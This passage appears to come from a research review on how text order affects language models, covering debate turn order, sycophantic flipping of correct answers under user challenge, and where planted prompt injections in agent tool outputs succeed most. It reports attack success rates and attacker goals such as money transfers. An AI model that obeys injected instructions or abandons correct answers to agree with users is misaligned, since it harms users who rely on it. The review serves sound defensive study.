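Debates also test this, because each model reads what the others have written before it replies. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) set up teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The three took turns answering a multiple-choice question over four rounds, and the majority in the last round decided the team's answer. The study used ten pairs of models and 798 questions.

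The researchers looked at questions on which the stronger and weaker models gave different answers when working alone, and the team chose one of those two answers. The stronger model's answer won 79.8% of the time when it spoke first in each round and 58.8% when it spoke last. The team's overall accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. Speaking last was a disadvantage, but a smaller one when the gap in ability between the models was larger.

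Another debate experiment suggests the opposite. According to Xu and colleagues, *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) reordered agents' independently written viewpoints in the text that the agents read before updating their answers. Viewpoints nearer the end had more influence on the outcome.

These results are compatible because one experiment changed only the position of finished viewpoints, while the other changed who spoke first, which also affects what everyone says afterwards. When the stronger model spoke last, both weaker models had answered before seeing its argument, and they held two of the three votes. It also had to reply to both of their messages, which may well have agreed with each other because they came from copies of the same model. Its disadvantage could come as much from being outnumbered, or from the others having already committed to answers, as from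 its place in the order.

The ferry agent's situation is closer to the experiment with finished viewpoints, because a harbour website doesn't rewrite its page in response to the timetable. But the agent chooses which page to open next, and it may write down a provisional conclusion as it reads.

### What could explain the disagreement?

The table compares four of these studies on two features that might matter: where the question appeared and whether the model could already have had an answer.

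| Study | Question relative to the evidence | Earlier answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurfalı and Östling | After | None, because the facts were invented | Usually the last claim, except near the beginning of the text |
| Naphade | Before | Yes, from training | First document |
| Igoe and colleagues | After | A guess from training | Earlier results |
| Xu and colleagues | Before | Yes, written down in the debate | First speaker |

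If the question comes before the documents, a model can read each document with the question in mind, because later tokens can draw on earlier ones. If the question comes last, the final document is the closest to it. Putting the question first could therefore produce primacy, and putting it last could produce recency. But Igoe and colleagues put the hypothesis after the evidence and still found primacy, so the position of the question can't explain the whole disagreement. Measuring its contribution would require moving the question while leaving the conflicting documents unchanged.

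Naphade cut each document to about 400 words, so the models in the order test read far less than the 5,000 words in the Xaltruvia experiment. More text could weaken the first claim's advantage by pushing it further from the answer. However, the Xaltruvia texts were all about the same length, and the preferred claim still changed with the layout. Length in tokens may also be the wrong measure. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) relates the biases to how much of the model's maximum context the input fills. By that measure, 7,000 tokens might be long for one model and short for another.

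Repeating a claim made it more influential in both Naphade and the Xaltruvia experiment, so repetition doesn't explain why the two found opposite order effects. But it can distort a test of order. If three late pages repeat a closure notice and only one early page lists the sailing, an agent that believes the notice may be responding to the number of pages rather than their order. A fair test needs the same number of pages for each claim.

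Differences between models explain part of the conflict. Naphade's one precise figure for primacy comes from Llama-3.1-70B. The closely related Llama-3.3-70B showed the weakest bias towards late claims about Xaltruvia, and it favoured the first claim in two of the three layouts in the table. The studies therefore largely agree on these two models. The Qwen results are less consistent, since Qwen2.5-32B favoured later claims about Xaltruvia while Qwen3-32B favoured the first document in GroupQA. These models are from different generations, which may explain the difference.

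Models can differ in whether they favor earlier or later text, even when the text has no meaning. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes a test in which one token appears several times among random tokens, each time followed by a different token. The token then appears once more at the end, and the model predicts what comes next. Mistral gave more probability to tokens that had followed the later appearances, while Falcon-Mamba favored those that had followed the earlier ones.

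*Fragile Preferences* (2025), a study of how models choose between options, found that whether models favored earlier or later options also depended on how good the options were. A measurement of a model's "recency bias" on one task may therefore not carry over to another.

Late claims had the clearest advantage where the models could have had no prior opinion, which suggests that earlier commitment may weaken the effect. But a prior belief doesn't produce an order effect by itself. In the Bayesian calculation, starting at 9 to 1 instead of 1 to 1 multiplies the final odds by nine whichever source comes first. To produce an order effect, commitment would have to change how the model reads the later material, for example by leading it to dismiss a document that contradicts the conclusion it has just reached.

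In *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths start from evidence that the order of information affects people differently depending on whether they update their beliefs as they go or only at the end. They tested many language models and found that the models did not follow this human pattern. Newer models also had stronger positional biases than their predecessors.

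Order also affects human judges, so they are not a neutral standard. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports a debate experiment in which people picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

There is some direct evidence that models rarely change their answers once they have given them. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that, across six settings, debaters ended with the option they started with in 92% to 97% of cases. Part of the reason is that many of them already largely agreed. But when the researchers instructed one debater to oppose the other, the other's position still barely changed. The probability that Qwen3.8-27B gave to its existing answer fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

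Commitment may also explain why reasoning helped in one study and not in another. Igoe and colleagues found that models showed less primacy bias when they reasoned before giving a probability than when they gave one immediately. Naphade asked for reasoning only after the model had given its first answer, and the average probability moved by less than half a percentage point. A model that has already answered may use its reasoning to defend that answer. However, the two studies measured different things, since Naphade looked at how much the answer changed overall and not at the effect of order.

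If so, a ferry agent that has written "the Saturday sailing is confirmed" in its notes would be harder to mislead with a late notice than one that hasn't yet written down a conclusion. In these experiments, though, the opposing material came from documents or other debaters, and models can behave quite differently when a user challenges their answer.

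## Why do models give up correct answers when challenged in the final turn?

Suppose the ferry agent has correctly told the traveller that the Saturday boat is running, and the traveller replies that the route is closed. Many models drop a correct answer when a user challenges it like this in the final turn, even though models debating each other mostly kept their initial option. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to match answers to what the user seems to believe. They usually measure it with a flip rate, the share of answers that change after a challenge.

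A model might change its answer when challenged because it defers to the user, finds the argument convincing, discovers a real mistake in its own work, or gives extra weight to the latest text. It might also have been unsure from the start and answered differently the second time. The rate of changed answers alone doesn't distinguish between these causes, so useful experiments hold some of them fixed.

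### The same argument in two settings

Kim and Khashabi started from a puzzle. Models give in easily to users who contradict them, yet developers also use models as judges that compare two answers and pick the better one, and they do this fairly well. The researchers tested three hypotheses:

- A model is more likely to adopt a conflicting answer when a user presents it as a rebuttal than when the model sees both answers together.
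- A rebuttal that includes reasoning succeeds more often than one that doesn't.
- Informal, personal phrasing makes a model more likely to give in.

The researchers drew 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. Eight models answered with written reasoning. The researchers then paired each model's answer with a conflicting one from another model, aiming for the model under test to be right in about half the pairs. In the rest, the conflicting answer was right. The conflicting answers were ordinary attempts at the questions and were not written to deceive.

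The table shows how often each model ended up with the other model's answer, either after a follow-up rebuttal that gave the other model's full reasoning or after judging the same two answers side by side.

| Model | Gave up a correct answer: rebuttal | Gave up a correct answer: side by side | Gave up a wrong answer: rebuttal | Gave up a wrong answer: side by side |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
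| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |
| Average | 45.2% | 31.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |

Seven of the eight models gave up correct answers more often after a rebuttal, although DeepSeek-V3's difference is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o mini gave them up less often. All eight models are now old, so the comparison between the two settings is more informative than the rates.

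The argument is the same in both settings, so its content cannot explain the gap. Its role in the conversation differs, but the design does not separate the effects of its timing, its source and the model's earlier answer. The debate results suggested that giving an answer makes a model defend it. If so, the earlier answer should have made the rebuttal less persuasive, and something else about the user's turn more than offset that effect.

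The success of a follow-up message placed last also depends on how much reasoning it includes. Messages with the other model's full reasoning succeeded 56.1% of the time on average, counting correct and wrong original answers together. The rate fell to 43.3% with half of the sentences removed and to 24.1% with only the answer. Even in last place, the answer alone succeeded less often than the full argument presented side by side (43.6%).

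The results for informal phrasing are harder to interpret because the formal messages also told the model to take its earlier analysis into account, so tone was not the only difference. Three short informal messages succeeded between 48.6% and 84.5% of the time, and the most successful one gave no reasons. The quality of the argument also had some effect. In a sample of 319 full rebuttals, another model scored the reasoning in the original answer and the rebuttal out of 25. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher than the original when the model accepted the rebuttal, and 2.58 points lower when it didn't.

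### An argument without overt disagreement

A user who objects gives the model an argument and also shows that someone disagrees. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tried to test the argument without the disagreement. They gave seven models 2,052 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly. They then showed the model a coherent argument for a wrong option, introduced only as reasoning that supported another choice, and asked the question again. They did not tell the model that it was wrong or express an opinion.

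The models still gave up between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers. The rates in between were about 23% for Gemma 4 26B and GPT-5.1, 39.3% for Qwen3.5-9B, 64.3% for Qwen3.5-4B and 75.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. So models can give up correct answers without overt social pressure. The design doesn't remove every social cue, though, because the argument still comes after the model's answer, and asking a question twice can hint that the first answer was wrong.

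Nikeghbal and colleagues found that the mean flip rate stayed between 47% and 50% whether the argument had one sentence or ten, although the two smaller Qwen models flipped about 10 percentage points more often with the longest arguments. Kim and Khashabi found that arguments with more reasoning were more effective against every model. The results may differ because Kim and Khashabi shortened arguments by cutting pieces out, while Nikeghbal and colleagues used arguments written to each length.

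Another condition added a note attributing the same argument to the model's own reasoning in an earlier session. The flip rate rose for all seven models, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Qwen3.5-4B went from 64.3% to 83.0% and GPT-5.1 from 23.4% to 30.4%, while Gemma 4 rose by less than a point. Since the argument was identical, the increase comes from the source it was attributed to. Agents reread their own notes at every step, so a mistake in those notes may influence them more than the same sentence on a web page. This is a reason for an agent's notes to record the source of each claim.

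Flip rates also varied by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. The researchers suggest that models are more likely to keep answers they can derive, and less likely to keep them where a plausible case exists for more than one option. Whether a ferry is running on Saturday fits neither description, because the question has one right answer but the agent can't derive it and has to rely on its sources.

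### Reworking the problem or giving in

Some flips have nothing to do with the challenge. To measure these, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed short conversations to eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each replay contained a question, an answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. A matched control deleted the user's line and changed nothing else. The effect of a challenge is then

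flip rate with the user's line − flip rate without it.

The subtraction matters because models change some answers when they are simply asked again. On the harder arithmetic problems in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without being challenged.

In one set of questions, Huang and Zhang had models judge 240 first-person short stories as "wrong" or "acceptable". They did not assume that either verdict was correct. They compared a user who stated the opposite opinion with one who questioned the answer without offering another. The stated opinion raised GPT-5-mini's flip rate by 38.1 points, while the bare question raised it by only 4.7. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. Claude Opus 5 did not move under either challenge. Across ten models, how far a model moved under one kind of challenge barely predicted how far it moved under the other. Both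 kinds came in the final turn, so a general preference for recent text cannot explain the difference.

Uncertainty explains part of the effect. The researchers had put each story to each model 21 times with no challenge, to see how consistent its verdicts were. Challenges had an effect almost 40 points larger when those verdicts were clearly split than when all 21 agreed. But even on stories with unanimous verdicts, a stated opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's flip rate by 17.5 points.

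The arithmetic problems had known answers, so Huang and Zhang could check whether a flip was an improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in about 15% of replies when nobody challenged it, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite challenges. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with working ended on the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 often flipped without redoing the calculation. When the user stated the opposite opinion, 98% of its replies with no visible working changed sides, and it gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. A single flip rate would count both models as giving way, although Sonnet was mostly correcting itself.

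Whether a model gives up a correct answer can also depend on what it has already written. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's first answer with text they had prepared. When the text was a full, correct derivation, challenges raised the flip rate by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the text gave only the result. This is encouraging for agents that write down their evidence as well as their conclusions. However, a derivation with a planted error also protected the wrong answer against some challenges, and the benefit of correct working was no longer clear on a new set of problems.

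### One challenge or several

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) challenged nine models three times in a row, using a test they call DuET-PD. After each challenge, they asked the original question again but kept this check out of the conversation history. The first challenge changed both answers and confidence the most, and later ones added less.

This result does not show that models become more resistant as a conversation goes on. Suppose every challenge had a 50% chance of flipping any answer that was still correct, and flipped answers stayed flipped. Of 100 correct answers, the first challenge would flip 50, the second 25 and the third about 12. The answers that survive the first challenge may also be the ones in which the model's confidence is highest. The result also does not show that an early challenge works better than a late one, because every model's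 first challenge came directly after its first answer.

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) found a similar pattern in six older or smaller models, using 1,236 yes-or-no questions and up to four attempts at persuasion. For Llama 3.2-3B, 82.5% of the answer changes came at the first attempt. GPT-4o mini resisted much longer. After four attempts, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 16% of general-knowledge questions and 57% of medical ones.

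Repeated pressure still has some effect on a more recent model. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which uses questions about images, reports that Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave in to pressure about 17% to 18% of the time in a single turn and about 24% over several turns. The rates were almost the same in the model's reasoning as in its final answers.

DuET-PD's best-known figures are for GPT-4o and are now out of date. After three misleading challenges, the model had given up 51% of its correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and its accuracy on all questions had fallen from 55.9% to 27.3%. Tan and colleagues also found that newer versions of three open models were easier to mislead on safety questions than their predecessors, and suggested that training on human preferences might be making models more agreeable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers models up to September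 2026 and finds no trend towards more sycophancy. However, it mainly measures how far a model's first response supports what the user is already inclined to do, which may not predict whether the model will retract a correct answer.

Model size also doesn't reliably predict how easily a model flips. Larger Qwen3.5 models flipped less in Nikeghbal and colleagues' test, but Huang and colleagues found the reverse in the older Qwen 2.5 family, where the 72-billion-parameter model resisted less than the 7-billion-parameter one.

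### Does reasoning help?

Nikeghbal and colleagues turned reasoning modes off, and nine of Huang and Zhang's eleven models ran with very little or no visible reasoning. The figures from both studies may therefore overstate how often the same models give up correct answers when they can reason first.

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B with reasoning turned on and off, using MMLU questions that the model had first answered correctly. With reasoning on, the models adopted a wrong answer less often, by an average of 3.4 or 10.4 percentage points depending on what the challenging message contained. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step also helped, but less.

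The gains are real but modest. The exact rates are uncertain because the correct answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D, so a preference for either letter would affect the results. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the letters, the rates changed but the differences between models stayed much the same.

Asking a model to report its confidence can make it easier to persuade. Psychologists have found that people who repeatedly express an attitude become harder to talk out of it. Huang and colleagues tested a similar idea by asking language models to give a confidence score with every answer. Average resistance to persuasion fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, although it rose in most cases for the two weakest models, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B. The researchers suggest that the scores are only loosely connected to whatever keeps an answer stable.

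Sonnet 4.6 did well on arithmetic when it went back to the problem and worked out the answer again. The ferry agent can't recalculate whether a pier is closed. Its equivalent is to reopen the operator's page or look for a second source. For an agent, the benefit of reasoning may therefore depend on whether it leads to another check.

### When the model ought to change its answer

Much of this research can fairly be criticised for treating stubbornness as a virtue. Models are often wrong, and users often know better. For example, a traveller who says a route is closed may be standing at the locked gate. A model should change its answer when given good enough evidence. Nikeghbal and colleagues tested only arguments for wrong options, so a low flip rate in their study could reflect either good judgement or a tendency to keep the same answer whatever the argument.

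Kim and Khashabi's design avoids this problem because about half of the challenges were correct. They define a correction rate:

correction rate = share of wrong answers given up − share of correct answers given up.

A model scores zero if it always adopts the challenger's answer or never changes its own. The average score was 24.6 points in side-by-side comparisons and 21.1 after a full rebuttal. The informal message that succeeded 84.5% of the time had a correction rate of only 17.1, because it led models to abandon correct and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

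Accuracy therefore fell less than the flip rates suggest. If half of the original answers are correct and the model always ends on one of the two answers, those averages give a final accuracy of about 62% side by side and 61% after a rebuttal. The small drop is reassuring for everyday use, where some challenges are right and some are wrong, but much less so for attacks. An attacker's claims are all false, so the model's greater willingness to accept good corrections doesn't help, and the relevant measure is the increase in correct answers given up, from 31.1% to 45.2%.

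Tan and colleagues also gave misleading challenges to models that had answered correctly and corrective ones to models that had answered wrongly. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with nearly every challenge on knowledge questions, accepting 98.7% of corrections but also giving up 96.7% of its correct answers. GPT-4o accepted fewer corrections (85.3%) but was much better at telling them apart from false claims.

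They then tried three ways to improve Llama-3.1-8B. One was a system prompt asking it to be cautious, accept correct information and not be swayed by incorrect information. The other two used preference training, which shows a model pairs of responses and teaches it to favour one of each pair. In one version, the favoured responses always rejected false claims. The other added examples that accepted valid corrections. The table gives the results after three challenges.

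| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge: gave up correct answers | Knowledge: accepted corrections | Safety: gave up correct answers | Safety: accepted corrections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Cautious system prompt | 94.8% | 98.6% | 81.1% | 87.3% |
| Trained only to resist | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Trained to resist and to accept | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

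A test that counted only misleading challenges would rank the resist-only model first by a wide margin, but that model almost never changed its answer, even when the challenge was correct. An agent that behaved this way would ignore the false closure notice, but it would also buy tickets when a storm really had damaged the pier.

Training in both directions worked well on safety questions but much less well on knowledge questions, where the model still gave up nearly three quarters of its correct answers. One likely reason is that the original model got only 37% of the knowledge questions right. A model that lacks the relevant facts has little to compare a correction against, and training it to be discerning cannot supply them.

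Zhao and colleagues told models to examine the logic and evidence of each message and to look for unsupported claims. This prompt consistently reduced how often the models gave up correct answers, but the researchers acknowledge that it can also suppress useful changes of mind.

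## Does an injection work better when an agent meets it late?

A user's message carries authority that a web page or file lacks, so an agent that gives in to its user may still ignore the last page it reads. To test whether timing matters, researchers have planted the same text at different points in an agent's work and counted how often the agent obeyed it.

Injections at the end of a single source usually succeed more often than those at its start, though the advantage ranges from large to negligible. But injections that the agent first meets at a late step of its task do not seem to succeed more often than those it meets early, and in two of three experiments they succeeded less often.

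### The start, middle and end of a source

Early evidence came from a simulated workplace in which agents handle email, bank payments, Slack messages and travel bookings. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recorded how far into a tool's output each injection ended, as a fraction of the output's tokens. Injections near the end succeeded most often. However, the researchers did not control these positions, which depended on how each tool arranged its data. Late injections may therefore also have differed from early ones in the tool that returned them and the task the agent was doing.

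Guo and colleagues chose the injection's position themselves. They built 30 tasks, ten each for tool use, coding and workflows. Each tool-use task combines six to eight AgentDojo tasks, and each coding task combines two to five programming problems. In the workflow tasks, the agent moves between four applications that software teams use. The tasks contain 36 kinds of location where an attacker could plant text, and they tested 24 attacker goals, such as transferring money or deleting a file.

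They kept the wording of the attack fixed and varied its location and whether it came at the start, middle or end of that location. A program then checked whether the agent had done what the attacker wanted. The rates below cover only cases where the planted text appeared word for word in what the agent retrieved.

| Tasks | Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |
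| Workflow | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |

The end has the highest rate in all three rows, but some rows are stronger evidence than others. In coding, the end beat the start by only 0.4 percentage points. In workflows, the rate more than doubled, but only from 2.3% to 5.7%. If each combination of ten tasks, four applications and five goals ran once, there were at most 200 trials in each position, so the difference is about seven successful attacks, which could easily be due to chance.

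The tool-use gap of 11.7 points is harder to dismiss because it comes from 120 pairings of a task with an attacker's goal, each tested with the injected text in several locations. But it covers only ten tasks and one model, and the researchers give no margin of error for it.

Guo and colleagues suggest a recency effect, because text at the end of a source is closer to the agent's next action. But GPT-4o did not follow injections in the middle noticeably more often than those at the start, as it should have if success rose steadily with closeness to the end. The locations also vary in size. One is the memo field of a bank transfer, where the start and end may be only a few words apart, and other records may follow it in the same output. The advantage could instead come from being the final item in a block of text, with nothing after it to return the model to the block's ordinary contents.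 The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of distance.

It is also unclear whether placing an instruction at the end makes it more persuasive or just more noticeable. In failed attacks where GPT-4o had read the planted text, it ignored the text in 81.3% of cases, explicitly refused in only 0.7%, and tried but failed to do what the attacker wanted in the other 18%. If most attacks fail because the model ignores the text, a position that draws more attention could raise the success rate without changing how the model judges the instruction.

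Position can affect the results only if the agent sometimes obeys the injection. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed the planted text in at most 2.6% of trials in any of the three areas. GPT-5.4 followed it in only 0.3% of tool-use trials, so the clearest position effect in the study comes from GPT-4o, a much older model. The study reports position figures only for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Among the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been a more informative test, since it obeyed in 67.0% of coding trials and 65.3% of workflow trials. The low rates come from one fixed wording of the injection, and the same models might respond differently to another.

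The type of file mattered more than the instruction's position within it. On average, GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction 2.6 times as often in a documentation file as in a code or data file. For comparison, Guo and colleagues also added the instruction to the end of the user's own request, and GPT-5.4 then obeyed every time for four of the seven coding goals. The user's request comes before every tool output, so recency cannot explain this result. GPT-5.4 was right to obey text that appeared to come from its user, and the comparison shows that an instruction's apparent source can matter much more than the few points gained from its position.

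### Other evidence on the end of a source

Mou and colleagues tested a similar placement in a different benchmark, ToolHazard-Bench. It has 87 tasks in 28 simulated environments, such as a hospital billing system and a railway booking service, with 512 tools in total. The tasks take about 15.6 steps on average. Language models wrote the environments, tasks and checking programs, and three master's students reviewed them. The students judged more than 99% of the 92 candidate tasks solvable, and the checking programs agreed with human judgement more than 95% of the time.

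A tool's response in this benchmark often has several fields an attacker could write in, such as a comment or a description. The researchers kept the type of attack fixed and put the instruction in the last such field, the second-to-last or a random one. Attacks succeeded more often in later fields. The paper shows this only in a chart, without giving the rates, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

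This agrees with the tool-use result, but later fields may also be different kinds of fields from earlier ones. If the last field is usually a free-text comment and an earlier one is a product description, an agent could treat them differently regardless of order. This is a serious alternative explanation, given how much the location mattered to GPT-5.4. Swapping the order of two fields without changing their contents would test it.

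There is also some evidence from models that read one long document and don't act as agents. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in papers, résumés, code changes and email threads of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The attacks remained effective whether the instructions were at the beginning, middle or end. However, the default model, Llama-3.1-8B, is small and old, and it followed the default attack every time with paper reviews and résumés, so those results could not show an effect of position.

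There is reasonable evidence that injections work better on some models when placed at the end of a source. The best evidence comes from Guo and colleagues' tool-use experiment, which changed the injection's position but kept its wording and location the same. The AgentDojo and ToolHazard results point in the same direction. The evidence does not establish that late placement works better on the strongest current models, which rarely obeyed the injections at all.

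### Putting something else last

Another way to test whether being near the end matters is to leave the injection in place and add something after it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks with thinking mode turned off.

Tool definitions are normally in the system prompt, near the start of the context. The researchers moved them to just after the newest tool output and kept the model and tasks the same.

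| | Banking: normal | Banking: definitions last | Slack: normal | Slack: definitions last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Where the injection ended in the context (median) | 96% | 26% | 100% | 25% |
| Attack success, counting partial compliance | 48% | 29% | 68% | 54% |
| Attack success, full goal only | 34% | 19% | 60% | 35% |

The first row gives the injection's position when the agent reads it, as a share of the context. In the normal layout, the injection was almost the last thing in the context. When the definitions came last, about three quarters of the context came after the injection, and the attack succeeded less often on both sets of tasks. This was true whether or not partial compliance, such as a payment to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line, counted as success.

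This is what we would expect if being near the end makes an injection more effective, but the move changes several other things:

- The user's request also ends up much further from the end, so the injection is not the only text that loses its place.
- Because of the causal mask, the model now processes the injection without access to the tool definitions. An instruction to send an email may mean less to a model that does not yet know it can send one.
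- The last thing the model reads is now a long list of available tools, which could change what it does next even with no injection present.
- The layout differs from the one that agents normally use, so the model may be worse at calling tools in general. An agent that makes more mistakes will fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's.

A test that inserted neutral text of the same length after the newest output, and left the tool definitions in the system prompt, would remove most of these differences. Without such a test, the fall from 48% to 29% is suggestive evidence that closeness to the end has an effect, but we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is.

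The result is a clearer warning about test design. Some test programs put tool instructions after the newest output. If those programs lower the injection success rate as this one did, they will make agents look safer than they are in the normal layout. Jia and colleagues advise against applying results from one layout to the other.

### Early and late steps

Mou and colleagues found that injections consistently succeeded more often when the agent met them earlier, the opposite of what we might expect if being recent helps an injection. They used the same benchmark and type of attack as in their test of fields, but varied the step at which the agent would first meet the instruction, choosing the earliest point available, the second earliest or a random one. The rates again appear only in a chart.

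None of the three settings reliably places the injection late. In a task of 15 steps, the second-earliest point may still be near the start, and a random point could be anywhere. The comparison therefore shows that the earliest point works better than the others, but it doesn't measure how well an injection works just before the agent finishes. An agent that meets an instruction early also has more steps left to obey it. The researchers kept only points that agents reached when doing the tasks without an attack, but an agent might take a different route on another run and miss a late one.

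Rashidi's experiment with GPT-4o-mini shows how much that last problem can matter. It used 20 short office tasks, each with an expected sequence of three tools. Each task ran three times, with an instruction planted in the output of a different tool each time. The injection succeeded 12 times at the first step and twice at the third, but the agent often finished before it reached the later tools. When asked what meetings the user had that week, for example, it checked the calendar and answered without opening the contact list that contained the injection.

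| Step with the injection | Trials | Never reached it | Reached it | Obeyed | Conditional rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 20 | 2 | 18 | 12 | 67% | 44–84% |
| Second | 20 | 13 | 7 | 4 | 57% | 25–84% |
| Third | 20 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 29% | 8–64% |

The intervals, calculated here from the counts by the Wilson method, give a range of true rates that are compatible with each result. They are very wide. To see how much of the decline comes from agents not reaching the text, suppose that GPT-4o-mini had obeyed two thirds of the injections it reached at every step. The overall success rate at both the second and third steps would then have been

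7/20 × 12/18 ≈ 23%,

or between four and five successes out of 20. The actual numbers were four and two. Nearly all of the drop from the first step to the second therefore comes from agents that never saw the injection. At the third step, the shortfall is fewer than three successes.

That shortfall could be chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.18 for the difference between 12 out of 18 and 2 out of 7. If the step made no difference, a gap at least this unusual would appear about 18% of the time. The test treats the trials as independent, although the same 20 tasks appear at every step.

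Some of the counts are uncertain. Rashidi inferred whether the agent had reached the injection from the number of tools it called, which assumes the agent called them in the expected order. In one of the two successes at the third step, the agent had opened the "third" tool early. Without that trial, the third row would show one success in six. A software bug also stopped the injection from reaching the agent in five combinations of task and step, which Rashidi describes as cases where the agent never encountered it. The study also tested limits on the number of turns, but the paper gives success rates of both 10% and 60% for the same condition, so those results are best set aside.

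The instruction did no better at the fourth and fifth steps, which the tasks did not require. The agent made the extra calls needed to reach it there in five trials and obeyed in none of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed at any step, so its results can't show whether timing matters. When the injection was at the first step, the model called no tools in nine of the 20 trials, and in the other 11 it called at least one tool but did not follow the instruction.

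Rashidi suggests that by the third step an agent has a clear picture of its task from earlier outputs, so it can more easily disregard an unrelated instruction. This resembles the effect of commitment in the debate experiments. But the tasks that lead an agent to a third tool may be harder to hijack for other reasons. Rashidi proposes adding neutral outputs before the injection to distinguish between these explanations.

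Guo and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of when an agent reads an injection. They took one workflow task in which GPT-5.4 had to read from four applications and wrote a version of the request for each of the 24 possible orders. They planted the instruction in each application in turn, with five attacker goals and three positions, which made 1,440 runs (24 × 4 × 5 × 3). Each application came first, second, third and last equally often, so differences between the applications could not be mistaken for an effect of order.

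| When the agent read the injected application | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conditional success rate | 6.8% | 3.5% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| 95% interval | 4.4–10.4% | 1.9–6.2% | 3.4–8.7% | 3.0–7.9% |

There is no clear trend, and the intervals overlap. Rates in the same runs varied somewhat more between applications, from 1.4% to 6.9%. Guo and colleagues conclude that reading order matters less than the injection's location and its position within that location.

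This is weak evidence that order makes no difference, because even the highest success rate comes from no more than about 24 successful attacks in 360 runs. The figures are compatible with an injection in the first application being about twice as effective as one in the last, or somewhat less effective. But they make it unlikely that reading the injection last makes it several times as likely to succeed, at least for this model and task. Repeating the test with a model that obeys injections more often would give much stronger evidence.

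The effect of task length could also be mistaken for an effect of timing. In additional coding tests, GPT-5.4's conditional success rate was 23.8% on tasks with a single problem, 12.2% on tasks with two or three, and 10.7% on tasks with four or five. Longer tasks give the agent more legitimate work to attend to, which may make a planted instruction less influential regardless of when the agent reads it. Comparing early injections in short tasks with late injections in long ones would therefore confuse the effects of length and timing.

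None of the three experiments on late-step placement found that agents are more likely to obey an instruction they meet later. A late injection is less of a threat overall when agents often finish before reaching it. It is still uncertain whether agents that do reach it resist it better than they would have earlier. ToolHazard's results suggest they do, Rashidi's sample is too small to tell, and the reading-order test results do not rule out a modest effect in either direction.

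### Why the two kinds of lateness can differ

An injection can work better at the end of a source without working better at a late step, because every tool output is the newest text in the context when it arrives. When the ferry agent opens the timetable at step two, the bottom of that page is the last outside text it has read. The same is true of the harbour's website when the agent opens it at step nine, so an instruction at the bottom of either page is equally close to the agent's next decision. Moving the instruction to the top of its page would put more text between it and that decision.

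This explanation works best when an agent obeys straight away. In Jia and colleagues' normal layout, the agent acted in the same step as reading the injection in 66% of the Slack runs where it obeyed, but in only 29% of such banking runs. In the rest, it acted later, often with newer tool outputs below the injection.

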